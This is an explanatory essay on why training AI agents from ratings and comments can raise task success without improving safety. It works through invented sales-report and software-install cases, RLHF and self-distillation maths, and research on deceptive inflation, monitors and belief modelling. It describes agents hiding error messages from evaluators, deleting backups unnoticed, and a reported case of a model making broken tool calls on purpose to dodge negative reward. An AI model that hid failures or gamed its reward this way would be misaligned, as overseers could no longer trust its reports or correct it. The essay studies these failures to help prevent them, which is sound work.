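# Consequences that feedback-givers cannot see, and why task success and safety can diverge

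## How agents learn from written feedback, and which consequences stay out of view

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by using software to read and write files, run programs, search the web and send messages. In the later stages of their training, agents learn in large part from feedback, meaning ratings and comments on their work from people or other AI systems. This feedback is a large part of why language models became useful assistants, but the person or system giving it (the feedback-giver, or evaluator) can object only to what they notice. When an agent finishes its task but also does damage that nobody notices, the feedback is good, and training on it can make the agent better at its tasks without stopping the damage.

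Here, *task success* means how well the work does what someone asked for, as far as anyone measures or judges it. *Safety* is the absence of harm to the user or anyone else from the agent's behaviour, including harm that nobody notices. *Approval* is what the feedback-giver thinks of the work when giving feedback. The *outcome* is what the work causes, including effects that people discover later or never.

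An invented case shows how approval, task success and the actual outcome can differ. A manager asks an agent to speed up the company's weekly sales report, which takes an hour to run. The agent gets it down to four minutes and tidies the layout. To free disk space, it deletes a folder of large files that held the only backup of last year's orders. It changes the script to read only the orders added since the previous run, so refunds that staff enter late never reach the running total. The new script also counts one small region twice, which makes the revenue figure on the front page about 3% too high. The manager opens the report and writes: "Much faster, and I love the layout. Next time put the regional chart first." Approval is high, and so is task success as far as the manager can judge it, but the outcome is much worse than either suggests.

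### Learning from ratings

The best-known way to train on feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it on a large scale for its InstructGPT models, teaching GPT-3 to follow written instructions with human preferences as the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. Next, they ask people to compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.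 The model being trained is the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose what to do next.

Most reward models rest on a simple formula for choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices, so its score estimates approval. Lambert calls it a proxy because developers have to assume that ratings given in a controlled setting match what later users want. Training on the proxy improves real quality at first, but training too hard then lowers it, which researchers call over-optimisation. The standard precaution is to penalise the policy for moving too far from the model it started as.

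The rater can also be an AI system, and often is because AI feedback costs less. Lambert puts the cost of one preference at a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a leading AI model.

Agents add another difficulty because one rating has to cover a long series of actions. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm weights each attempt by how far its score is above or below the group's average. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that this one value applies to every token, or word fragment, in the attempt. A well-rated attempt at the report task therefore reinforces the step that tidied the layout and the step that deleted the folder by the same amount. Over many attempts, the effect on the deletion averages out, as long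 as attempts that delete the folder score no better than attempts that keep it.

### Learning from comments

A feedback-giver can name the fault in a written comment. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for learning from written feedback and sorts them largely by when the feedback takes effect. In its example, a coding agent fixing a bug writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises the patch, all without any change to the underlying model. Developers later train the model on successful and failed runs, which changes how it handles every future task.

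The simplest way for an agent to learn from written feedback is to revise its work and take notes. The agent in the example moves the regional chart to the front, and it can also write down the preference for next time. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a feature like this called auto memory. Anthropic says that Claude writes these notes itself, based on a user's corrections and preferences, and that they load at the start of later sessions as context rather than binding settings. The agent would note something about charts from the manager's message, but nothing about backups.

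How much an agent can learn from such notes depends on the feedback behind them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents with fixed weights that learn only through memory, from feedback given after the task ends. The weakest feedback is a single bit that shows whether the final state of the database matches the correct one. That bit still comes from a check of the whole database, which would catch a stray deletion inside it. The paper's real-world equivalents include a customer confirming that the problem is solved and a reviewer signing off, but these people usually look at far less.

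A more involved method trains the model on its own corrected work. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a version in which a language model takes a draft and a comment on it and writes several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the developers train a model to produce that revision directly from the original request. Only large models could make use of a comment. On a test of removing offensive words from sentences, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, includes a similar loop in which the model criticises its own answer against a list of written principles, revises it, and is then trained on the revision.

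In both cases the training target is the whole revised output. The revised sales report puts the regional chart first, as the manager wanted, but still has the wrong revenue figure below it. A model trained on this report learns to produce both the chart placement and the error. Picking the best of several revisions would not help, because they are judged by how well they follow the comment about charts.

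The newest method gives feedback on single steps. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used it to train Composer 2.5, the coding model it released in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that an agent's run can stretch over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a reward at the end is a poor guide to which decision helped or hurt. The developers therefore pick a point in the run where the model could have done better and insert a short hint there. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to what it might write next. The model with the hint serves as the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only, so the model learns to behave more as if it had read the hint. The ordinary reward for the full run stays in place.

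Cursor gives the example of a model that calls a tool it does not have. The model gets a "Tool not found" error, then makes hundreds of valid calls, and its final reward barely drops. A hint that begins "Reminder: Available tools…" and lists them makes the wrong call less likely and a valid one more likely. In Lambert's simplified account, a judging model reviews the runs with a list of common bugs and inserts the hints. It inserts no hint for a fault that is not on the list and that it does not otherwise detect.

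Hübotter and colleagues give a smaller example of the same mechanism. Someone asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model writes one, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The model then scores its existing answer again with the comment in view. For each token, the training signal is

log [ P(token | request, comment) / P(token | request) ].

The value is negative where the comment makes the token less plausible. In this example, it stayed close to zero nearly everywhere and turned negative at the mistake. On a set of competitive programming problems, where the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared kinds of feedback and found the largest gains from critiques that follow the model's reasoning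 step by step. These gains were 16.11 percentage points more than with a right-or-wrong reward alone and 5.27 more than with showing the teacher a reference solution. They attribute this to such critiques changing only the tokens where the reasoning fails. This precision also means that a harmful step that draws no comment gets no correction from the hint.

The hints can come straight from ordinary use. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a model reads whatever followed the agent's action, either the user's next message or the output of a tool, and writes a hint of one to three sentences if it finds something useful there. Its instructions include a rule of thumb that a tool output without an error generally means the action was appropriate. That is sensible for most actions. But deleting a folder also succeeds without an error, and the manager's next message is about a chart. (El and Zou (2025), in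 *Moloch's Bargain*, use comments in yet another way, training a model to predict what an audience will write about its messages as well as which message it will choose.)

### Three kinds of consequence that escape correction

The deleted backup is an *unobserved side effect*, a change that the agent makes beyond its task and that the feedback-giver does not see. The manager looks at the report and has no reason to look at the disk. Anyone who read a log of the agent's commands would find the deletion, but the manager lacks access to the log or the time to read it. Theorists model this situation as partial observability, in which the evaluator sees only part of what happened.

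The missing refunds are a *delayed harm*. Suppose they inflate the running total by 500 euros a week. The error is 500 euros when the manager writes the comment and 26,000 euros after a year. The manager could have inspected every file in the company at that first point and found almost nothing wrong, because most of the harm had not happened yet. Someone who read the new script closely might have foreseen it, but predicting harm is harder than observing it.

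Training on real use tends to rely on feedback that arrives quickly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. Feedback on a suggested edit arrives within an hour. They expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging a complete piece of work. One of their measures, whether an agent's edit stays in the codebase, captures slightly later consequences than a user's first reaction does. But users who react within hours won't see an error that takes months to build up.

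The revenue figure is a *convincing error*, a wrong output that the feedback-giver accepts as right. The manager reads it on the front page but doesn't correct it, because it looks like last week's figure and nothing prompts a second look. Access to more files would help only if the manager used them to recompute the total. Having the agent criticise its own report might not help either. Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction suffers when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that produced the work, and that a model cannot find an error that comes from a gap in its own knowledge.

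A single act can belong to more than one kind. Deleting a backup, for example, is invisible at first and causes harm later, when someone needs the backup.

### The claim as four premises

The argument that feedback can improve task success while safety stands still or gets worse has four parts:

1. Feedback depends on what the feedback-giver observes, and on what they make of it.
2. Training on feedback moves an agent towards behaviour that earns more approval.
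3. Some harms do not lower approval.
4. Some of those harms also make task success cheaper, or make the work look better.

Premise 1 is the reason to expect premise 3. For a harm to persist, only premise 3 has to hold. If the manager rates the report the same whether the backup is intact or gone, the rating gives the agent no reason to change what it does. For the harm to increase, premise 4 must also hold. The agent then gets more approval by the harmful route, and the training described in premise 2 makes that route more common.

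The mathematics of RLHF makes the difference exact, at least in an idealised case. Lambert derives the policy that training would reach if it fully optimised the reward under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the answer's score and β the strength of the penalty. Now take two ways of speeding up the report that differ only in whether the agent deletes the backup. Dividing one probability by the other gives

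odds of deletion after training = odds before × e^((r(delete) − r(keep)) / β).

If runs that delete the backup score the same as runs that don't, the odds of deletion stay the same, and an agent that deleted the backup in one run out of 20 keeps doing so at that rate. If deletion makes the report faster and raises the score by 2β, the odds grow about 7.4 times and the share of runs with a deletion rises from 5% to 28%. If deletion instead slowed the work and lowered the score by 2β, the share would fall below 1%, even though nobody had noticed the harm.

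In real training, a model generalises from one situation to others. An agent scolded for deleting a visible file may become more careful with files that nobody checks. Praise for speed may just as well make it more careless everywhere. An unchanged rate of harm is therefore only the default expectation under premise 3. Even if the rate per task stays constant, total harm increases if good ratings lead people to give the agent more work.

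Cursor encountered an example of what premise 4 describes. Its training system used to discard examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, since it then never received a negative reward. This is *reward hacking*, raising the training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The gap was in the training system rather than in a person's feedback, but the logic is the same, because the model used failures that weren't penalized to avoid failures that were. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

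All three harms in the sales report could satisfy premise 4. Deleting the folder freed space that the faster script needed, and skipping old orders accounts for much of the time saved. Counting a region twice makes revenue look higher than it is, which a manager is likely to welcome. If the script had left the region out instead, the manager might have looked for the cause of the lower figure.

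## Theory: what an agent learns from an evaluator with a partial view

The four premises don't establish how careless an evaluator has to be before training favours a harmful act. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) answer this with a mathematical model of RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They keep the usual idealisation of one evaluator with stable values who compares pairs of runs, and drop only the assumption that the evaluator sees everything that happened. In their model, even a fairly suspicious evaluator can train an agent to hide its failures.

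### The objective that training maximises

In this model, a state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including parts that nobody looks at, such as the contents of a disk. Each state has a reward, which measures how much the evaluator would value that state if they knew about it. A run of the agent is a sequence of states, s, and its return, G(s), is the sum of their rewards. The true value of a policy, J, is the average return over the runs it produces.

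The agent sees the states, but the evaluator sees only an observation o, for example a log file. Different runs can leave the same log. After reading it, the evaluator holds a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each run that might lie behind the log. They value the log at the average return under that belief:

believed value of o = sum over all runs s of B(s | o) × G(s).

To compare two runs, the evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with these believed values as the scores.

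Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices between logs as choices between the runs themselves. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns to give each run the believed value of its log. Lang and colleagues call this score G_obs and its average over a policy's runs J_obs. Training maximises J_obs, the policy's approval value, which depends on how good the evaluator believes the outcomes were, instead of J, which depends on how good they actually were. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model.

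### An agent that can hide its errors

Lang and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent that installs software by typing commands and an evaluator that reads only the log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to a command to discard the error messages, so that the log doesn't show when an installation has failed.

A version of the paper's example with simpler numbers shows the effect. A successful installation is worth 1 and a visible failure −1. A hidden failure is worth −2, because the user goes on to rely on software that isn't installed. Installation succeeds half the time. Successes and hidden failures both leave a clean log. The evaluator believes a clean log means success with probability 0.8, and so values it at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4.

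| Policy | True value (J) | Approval value (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Report errors openly | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3 |
| Hide errors | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 | 0.4 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors, although that policy is worse by the evaluator's own standards. This happens even though the evaluator already suspects that one in five clean logs conceals a failure.

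Suppose the evaluator assigns probability b to success after seeing a clean log. It then gives the log an approval of b − 2(1 − b) = 3b − 2. The two policies get the same approval when the installation succeeds, so they differ only when it fails. A hidden failure gets 3b − 2 and a visible one gets −1, so hiding gets more approval whenever b is above one third. Open reporting gets more approval only if the evaluator believes that more than two in three clean logs conceal a failure.

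In the paper's own version, a successful installation prints a message, and a silent log means that the agent either hid a failure or never tried. The penalty is 5 for a visible failure and 5 + r for a hidden one. Training teaches the agent to hide errors unless the evaluator, on seeing a silent log, thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/(5 + r), which is 83% when r = 1. Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents on this example, and the agents' behaviour switched exactly at this threshold.

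### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The general result uses two measures of the evaluator's error. The *overestimation error* of a run, E⁺, is the amount by which the run's believed value exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error*, E⁻, is the amount by which the run's true return exceeds its believed value, or zero if it doesn't. Each can be averaged over all the runs of a policy.

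A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if both its average overestimation error and its approval value are higher. Hiding errors fits this definition. The evaluator never overestimates a run when errors are reported openly, but overestimates each failure by 2.4 when they are hidden, an average of 1.2 per run. The definition applies whether or not the agent intends to mislead anyone.

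A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value than a reference policy. The agent gives the evaluator a more accurate picture of its good work, but sacrifices too much true value to do so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

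In the second software example, the same task can lead to either fault. The agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally prints nothing, but the agent can turn on a detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, training teaches the agent to print the log. If the evaluator puts that chance at 90%, the agent learns to skip NumPy, because silence earns almost full credit and avoids the risk of a visible failure.

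Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises J_obs but not J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, when compared with a policy that maximises J but not J_obs. Their theorem assumes that each run fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that training finds the best policy for a reward model built on unlimited comparisons.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any run, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

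J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻.

Moving from the truly best policy to the one with the most approval raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Deceptive inflation is a rise in both overestimation and J_obs, and overjustification is a fall in both underestimation and J. In the installation example, the left side rises from −0.3 to 0.9, entirely because overestimation increases.

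Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a condition on the evaluator's errors. A worse policy can win only if those errors favour it by at least as much as it loses in true value. Hiding errors loses 0.5 in true value but gains 1.2 from the evaluator's errors, so it wins by 0.7.

A partial view doesn't always lead to a bad policy. With b below one third, training would have found the honest policy. Overestimation alone also doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best available action looks better than it is, and another in which training picks an inferior action that looks worse than it is.

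An evaluator also can't always fix the problem by rating differently. Lang and colleagues show this with three abstract actions, which we can illustrate with the agent that sped up the sales report. Suppose it has two ways to do the job. One keeps the backup and is the better choice, but occasionally crashes, and the manager sees the crash. The other deletes the backup and never crashes. The finished reports look identical, so the manager has to give them the same rating. If that rating is higher than the rating for a crash, the agent learns to delete the backup, because that method never crashes. If it is lower, the agent learns to crash on purpose. If the two ratings are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer the careful method.

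### When ratings cannot reveal what the evaluator values

The problem arises partly because standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything. Developers could try to correct for this by modelling what the evaluator saw and believed, then using that model to infer the evaluator's values from the ratings. Lang and colleagues ask how well this could work if the developers knew B exactly and had unlimited comparisons.

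In the installation example, the ratings show that the evaluator values a clean log at 0.4, and the developers know that this is an average weighted 0.8 on success and 0.2 on a hidden failure. Values of 1 for success and −2 for a hidden failure fit, but so do values of 0 and 2, which would make a hidden failure better than a success. An agent trained on the first pair of values reports its errors, while one trained on the second hides them. Comparing more logs cannot show which pair is right, because success and hidden failure produce the same clean log. A written comment could, if the evaluator thinks to mention hidden failures.

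In general, the ratings determine the return function up to a constant and up to what Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*, written ker B ∩ im Γ. The set ker B contains every change to the values of runs that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever they observe. For example, lowering the value of success by 1 and raising the value of a hidden failure by 4 is such a change, since 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. The set im Γ contains the changes that could come from assigning rewards to individual states. A change that belongs to both sets leaves every rating unchanged.

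The second condition sometimes removes the ambiguity. A state that appears in an unclear run may also appear in a clear one, and the rating of the clear run then determines the state's value, as in the NumPy example. In another example, two hidden states look the same but tend to last for different lengths of time, so the evaluator's reactions to short and long delays are enough to distinguish them.

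Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of the two installation tasks, with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. Corrected training, which was given the evaluator's beliefs, found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also describe a case where the correction can do worse than standard RLHF, because a value function that fits all the ratings leads to a worse policy.

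In practice, developers would know the evaluator's beliefs only roughly. A robustness theorem bounds the resulting error, but only when there is no ambiguity. If the assumed beliefs are off by a small amount ρ, the inferred return function is off by at most ρ times the size of the true one, times a factor that depends on the beliefs. This factor becomes large when the beliefs barely distinguish one set of values from another.

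### Proposed remedies

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make belief modelling more realistic. They start from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and approved. If developers knew the evaluators believed this, they could attribute the approval to grasping, which the evaluators wanted, and reward real grasps.

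However, people don't form probabilities over whole sequences of states, and they couldn't write them all down. Lang and Forré assume instead that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether the ball is in the hand. The ambiguity then disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, across everything they observe, vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Background knowledge can also help. In one of their examples, an evaluator watches a hand press a button but sees the scene only from below. The ratings leave the evaluator's values ambiguous until the developers also assume that the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation. Lang and Forré suggest that, in practice, a large AI model's internal representations could stand in for the evaluator's features, but they leave the experiments to future work.

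Their version also covers convincing errors. An evaluator may see a complete mathematical proof and still wrongly believe it is correct. This affects training in the same way as a false belief about something the evaluator can't see.

Other remedies let evaluators see more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a small number of ratings from evaluators who inspect everything with a larger number of ratings that take less effort. They also suggest letting evaluators question the agent about what they can't see. Questioning helps only if the agent's answers reflect what it has registered, and researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that.

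Li and colleagues reject hand-written belief models as unworkable for agents that act and write freely. They train a second model, the monitor, to read the agent's full run and describe any deception in words. A fixed verifier checks the description against the run. If the description holds up, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty. Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier, and a penalty larger than what deception gains from the evaluator's errors, the agent's best response is to be honest. A fallible verifier also works if its errors are small enough that correct descriptions still score higher than false ones and the penalty is still large enough. In the installation example, hiding brings 0.7 more approval per run and half the runs contain a hidden failure, so a penalty above 1.4 for each one caught would make honesty the better choice for the agent.

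They tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Compared with the strongest alternative, it improved success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% in a simulated web shop. The monitor can expose only what happens during the run, so it would expose the agent deleting the backup but not the refunds that staff enter months later.

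### Objectives that leave out what people value

An evaluator with a partial view relies on beliefs about what it cannot see. An older model, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), covers the simpler case in which the agent's objective omits some of the things people care about. It describes the world as a list of attributes that a person values, only some of which are in the agent's objective. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources mean that they cannot all increase forever.

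Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality pushes both to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. In the example, the system starts from a ranking with plenty of diversity and well-being. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

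Two theorems address this pattern. If the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value, because as long as some of it remains, the agent can trade it for a little more of something the objective includes. This may still be tolerable if the lowest value isn't very bad.

The other theorem gives the conditions for a disaster, in which overall utility eventually drops below any given level. First, the set of states that are both possible and reasonably good must be compact, which implies that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns from each attribute are a typical reason for this. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough, and the agent must keep optimising to the limit. Under these conditions, the loss occurs whatever algorithm the agent uses and whichever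 attributes the designer leaves out. If the first condition fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete objective.

The resource limit gives a reason to expect premise 4, that some harms make task success easier. An agent can use up attributes that the objective ignores to improve the ones it mentions, just as the old orders were a source of disk space for the faster report. But the model assumes that all attributes trade off against each other, while in practice many safe choices barely hinder an agent. A single office task also ends long before the limit that the theorem describes. The model therefore shows that agents are pushed toward sacrificing ignored attributes, but it gives little basis for estimating how much harm one task will do.

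Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work within their model. The first is for the agent to leave all omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain for the person. The second is for the person to keep updating the objective to include whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the agent can be wasteful, the person can guarantee no better outcome than switching it off at once.

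The second remedy depends on the person seeing the full state of the world before each update. A manager who never looks at the disk has no reason to add backups to the objective. Economists call a related difficulty the principal–agent problem, in which an employer sets incentives for someone whose actions they can only partly observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws the same parallel for AI.

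### How much depends on the assumptions

Lang and colleagues hold the evaluator's beliefs fixed while the agent changes, but real beliefs can shift too. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their stated preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. Dandekar also proves a bound on the final policy's error that depends on how far the evaluator's beliefs are from an ideal set. Developers can therefore try to improve the policy by moving evaluators' beliefs closer to that set.

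In the best case, the evaluator knows which policy produced each run and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J, which removes the problem. In the installation example, this evaluator would value a clean log at 1 if it came from an agent that reports its errors and at −0.5 if it came from one that hides them. Open reporting would therefore score higher overall, at 0 compared with −0.5 for hiding errors.

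Experience alone does not make the evaluator suspicious enough to deter hiding. Suppose the agent always hides its errors, and the evaluator learns from user complaints that only half of all clean logs mean success. This belief is correct and makes a clean log worth −0.5, while a visible failure is still worth −1. If the agent began to report its errors, it would earn 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.75, so training continues to favour hiding. The evaluator's ratings are right on average, but they still penalise honesty because the evaluator cannot tell an honest run's clean log from any other. With these numbers, a correct belief never falls below 0.5, well above the one third at which hiding loses its advantage. This evaluator would deter hiding only if a hidden failure were worth less than −3.

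The reward model learns G_obs exactly only with unlimited data. With fewer comparisons, it makes its own mistakes, which may weaken or strengthen the agent's incentive to hide errors. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because it brings the reward model closer to G_obs.

The theorem's conclusion does not require full optimisation, because the proof rests on a lemma about any two policies. If one policy has a higher approval value and a lower true value than the other, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the other. The result therefore applies to any stretch of training that raises approval while lowering true value. The strength of training affects how common the bad behaviour becomes. By Lambert's formula, the 0.7 advantage in approval would raise the share of runs in which an agent hides errors from 5% to about 18%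 with a penalty of β = 0.5, and to 98% with β = 0.1.

Several simplifications make the model too favorable to RLHF. The evaluator weighs all possibilities without bias, which people don't do. The agent also can't influence what the evaluator sees except by changing the state of the world. Lang and colleagues set aside the case of an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that their savings are growing. This is a large omission because agents built on language models routinely write the summaries people use to judge them.

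Another limitation is the model's time frame. *RLHS* (2025), which proposes training on simulated hindsight, objects that the model counts the user's welfare only during the interaction. One could extend each run to include the following months, which the evaluator would not observe. The rating would then depend on how well the evaluator predicts those months, and prediction is the weak point in the case of the missing refunds.

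### From incentives to trained models

A proof about which policy gets the most approval doesn't establish what a particular model will learn. Training can reinforce only what the agent tries, so an agent that never discards an error message during training is never rewarded for it, however much approval it would have received. Models also have habits from earlier training, including honest reporting, that may persist despite a weak incentive to change. Generalisation between tasks can make discarding errors more or less likely. The mathematics also doesn't estimate how often real evaluators face two runs that look alike but differ in value, or what evaluators believe in those cases.

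Some evidence suggests that models follow such incentives more closely as training goes on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late version of a model from the same kind of reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each version one of two beliefs: that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The early version broke an explicit promise in 40% of cases when it expected the grader to reward task completion and 24% when it expected the grader to reward honesty. In the late version the gap was much larger, and the rate fell to 9% when the model expected a reward for honesty. A second test, on falsifying logs, showed the same pattern. These models were responding to what they believed the grader would reward, and the tests did not show them learning to exploit a blind spot. But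 a model that adjusts its honesty to the grader is more likely to behave as the theory predicts when the grader cannot see a failure.

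## What written comments and AI critics can add to a rating

An evaluator can tell an agent much more with written comments than with a score. The extra detail helps with faults the evaluator saw, but it cannot cover events that left no evidence the evaluator could see.

### The limit on what a comment conveys about events

Write X for what the agent did and caused, O for what the evaluator observed, and C for the comment. The evaluator brings knowledge and tastes of their own, but these were in place before the run. What happened in the run can affect the comment only by way of the observation:

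X → O → C.

The probability that an outcome x leads to a comment c is therefore

P(c | x) = sum over all observations o of P(c | o) × P(o | x).

If two outcomes produce the same observations with the same probabilities, comments based on those observations cannot show which outcome occurred. The manager's sales report looks the same whether the backup is intact or gone, so a ten-page review of that report would reveal no more about the backup than a star rating.

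Often the observation reveals only part of what happened. The data processing inequality from information theory, I(X; C) ≤ I(X; O), covers this case. Mutual information, I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent's software installations succeed half the time, and it hides half of its failures. The log then looks clean in 75% of runs. Before anyone reads the log, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the software works, and reading the log removes 0.31 bits on average. A comment written from the log cannot provide more information than that about whether the software works. Someone who had only the comments could say correctly whether the installation worked in at most 75% of runs, because the hidden failures look like successes.

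Comments improve on ratings in the step from O to C because they can pass on more of what the evaluator saw. A yes-or-no rating carries at most one bit of that information, while a comment that identifies one of a thousand equally likely faults carries about ten. This fits the gains Hübotter and colleagues found on programming problems, where error messages and failed tests had already exposed the faults.

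Comments also make better use of rare discoveries than scores do. Suppose the agent gains half a point for speed with each deletion, and somebody discovers one deletion in 50 because they happen to look for the folder. If the agent loses 10 points for each discovery, it still gains an average of 0.3 points per deletion, so training on scores alone reinforces deletion. A single comment, "You deleted our only backup", could change the agent's behaviour in every later run if the agent stored it and applied it properly. But nobody can write that comment if no deletion is ever discovered.

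### Three ways round the limit

The inequality limits what a comment can convey about events, but not what it can convey about the evaluator's wishes. The agent often knows the events already, as it does when it has typed the command that deleted the folder.

A comment can state a general rule. A manager who has never heard of the backup can write, "Never delete a file you didn't create without asking me," and the agent can apply the rule because it knows it didn't create the backup. In training that compares a model's choices with and without a hint, this rule should make the deletion command less likely and so correct a step that the manager never saw. A rule can also settle a question that ratings leave open, as "a hidden failure is worse than one you report" would in the installation example.

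A rule works only when the agent recognises a case it covers. An agent that counts a region twice by mistake breaks the rule "get the figures right" without knowing it. Tayal and colleagues observe that more detailed wording does not necessarily help, because the agent must still be able to translate the words precisely into actions it can carry out. An agent told to "take care with our data", for example, must still decide whether that covers clearing disk space.

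A comment can also request more information, such as "Attach a list of every file you change or delete." The manager then sees more of the next run, but still can't judge consequences that remain out of view. The manager also has to suspect that files matter and find time to read the list. If the agent writes the list, the manager has to rely on the agent's honesty. A list generated by the operating system avoids that problem.

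Finally, the agent may infer wishes that nobody has stated. Few managers tell a new employee not to destroy the only copy of last year's orders. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of such expectations. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that this training gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values. The article adds that written principles depend on this understanding, since a model must know what "harmless" means to follow an instruction to be harmless.

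Good inferences about people's wishes give training a better starting point, but Lambert's formula shows that a strong enough reward for unobserved harm can still overcome it. Suppose prior knowledge lowers the starting rate of backup deletion from one run in 20 to one in 1,000. If deletion leaves the score unchanged, the rate stays at one in 1,000. If deletion raises the score by twice the penalty strength β, the rate rises to about 0.7%, compared with 28% for an agent that started at one in 20. If it raises the score by 8β, even the agent that started at one in 1,000 ends up deleting the backup in about 75% of runs.

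### Rules that spread too far

A rule that covers unseen cases needs the right scope, and models have often applied such rules too broadly or too narrowly. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied requests such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They collected 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts, writing half themselves and generating the rest with GPT-4. They then tried several ways of teaching this feedback to Mistral-7B, a small open model.

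One score measured how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, with 1 as the best result. A second measured how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply, with 0 as the best. Putting the feedback in the prompt, with an instruction to use it only when relevant, scored 0.68 on the first and 0.50 on the second, so the model was also changing many answers it should have left alone. Asking the model to reason first about whether the feedback applied lowered the second score to 0.25, but it also lowered the first to 0.40.

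The paper's own method uses a stronger model to write some requests that the feedback applies to and others that only resemble them. If the feedback is "answer Python coding questions with code only", a question about how to write a queue in Python is within its scope, and one about whether Python or Julia is more popular is just outside it. Training then teaches the model to prefer revised answers for requests within the scope and to keep its old answers for the others. The method scored 0.56 for wanted change and 0.15 for unwanted change.

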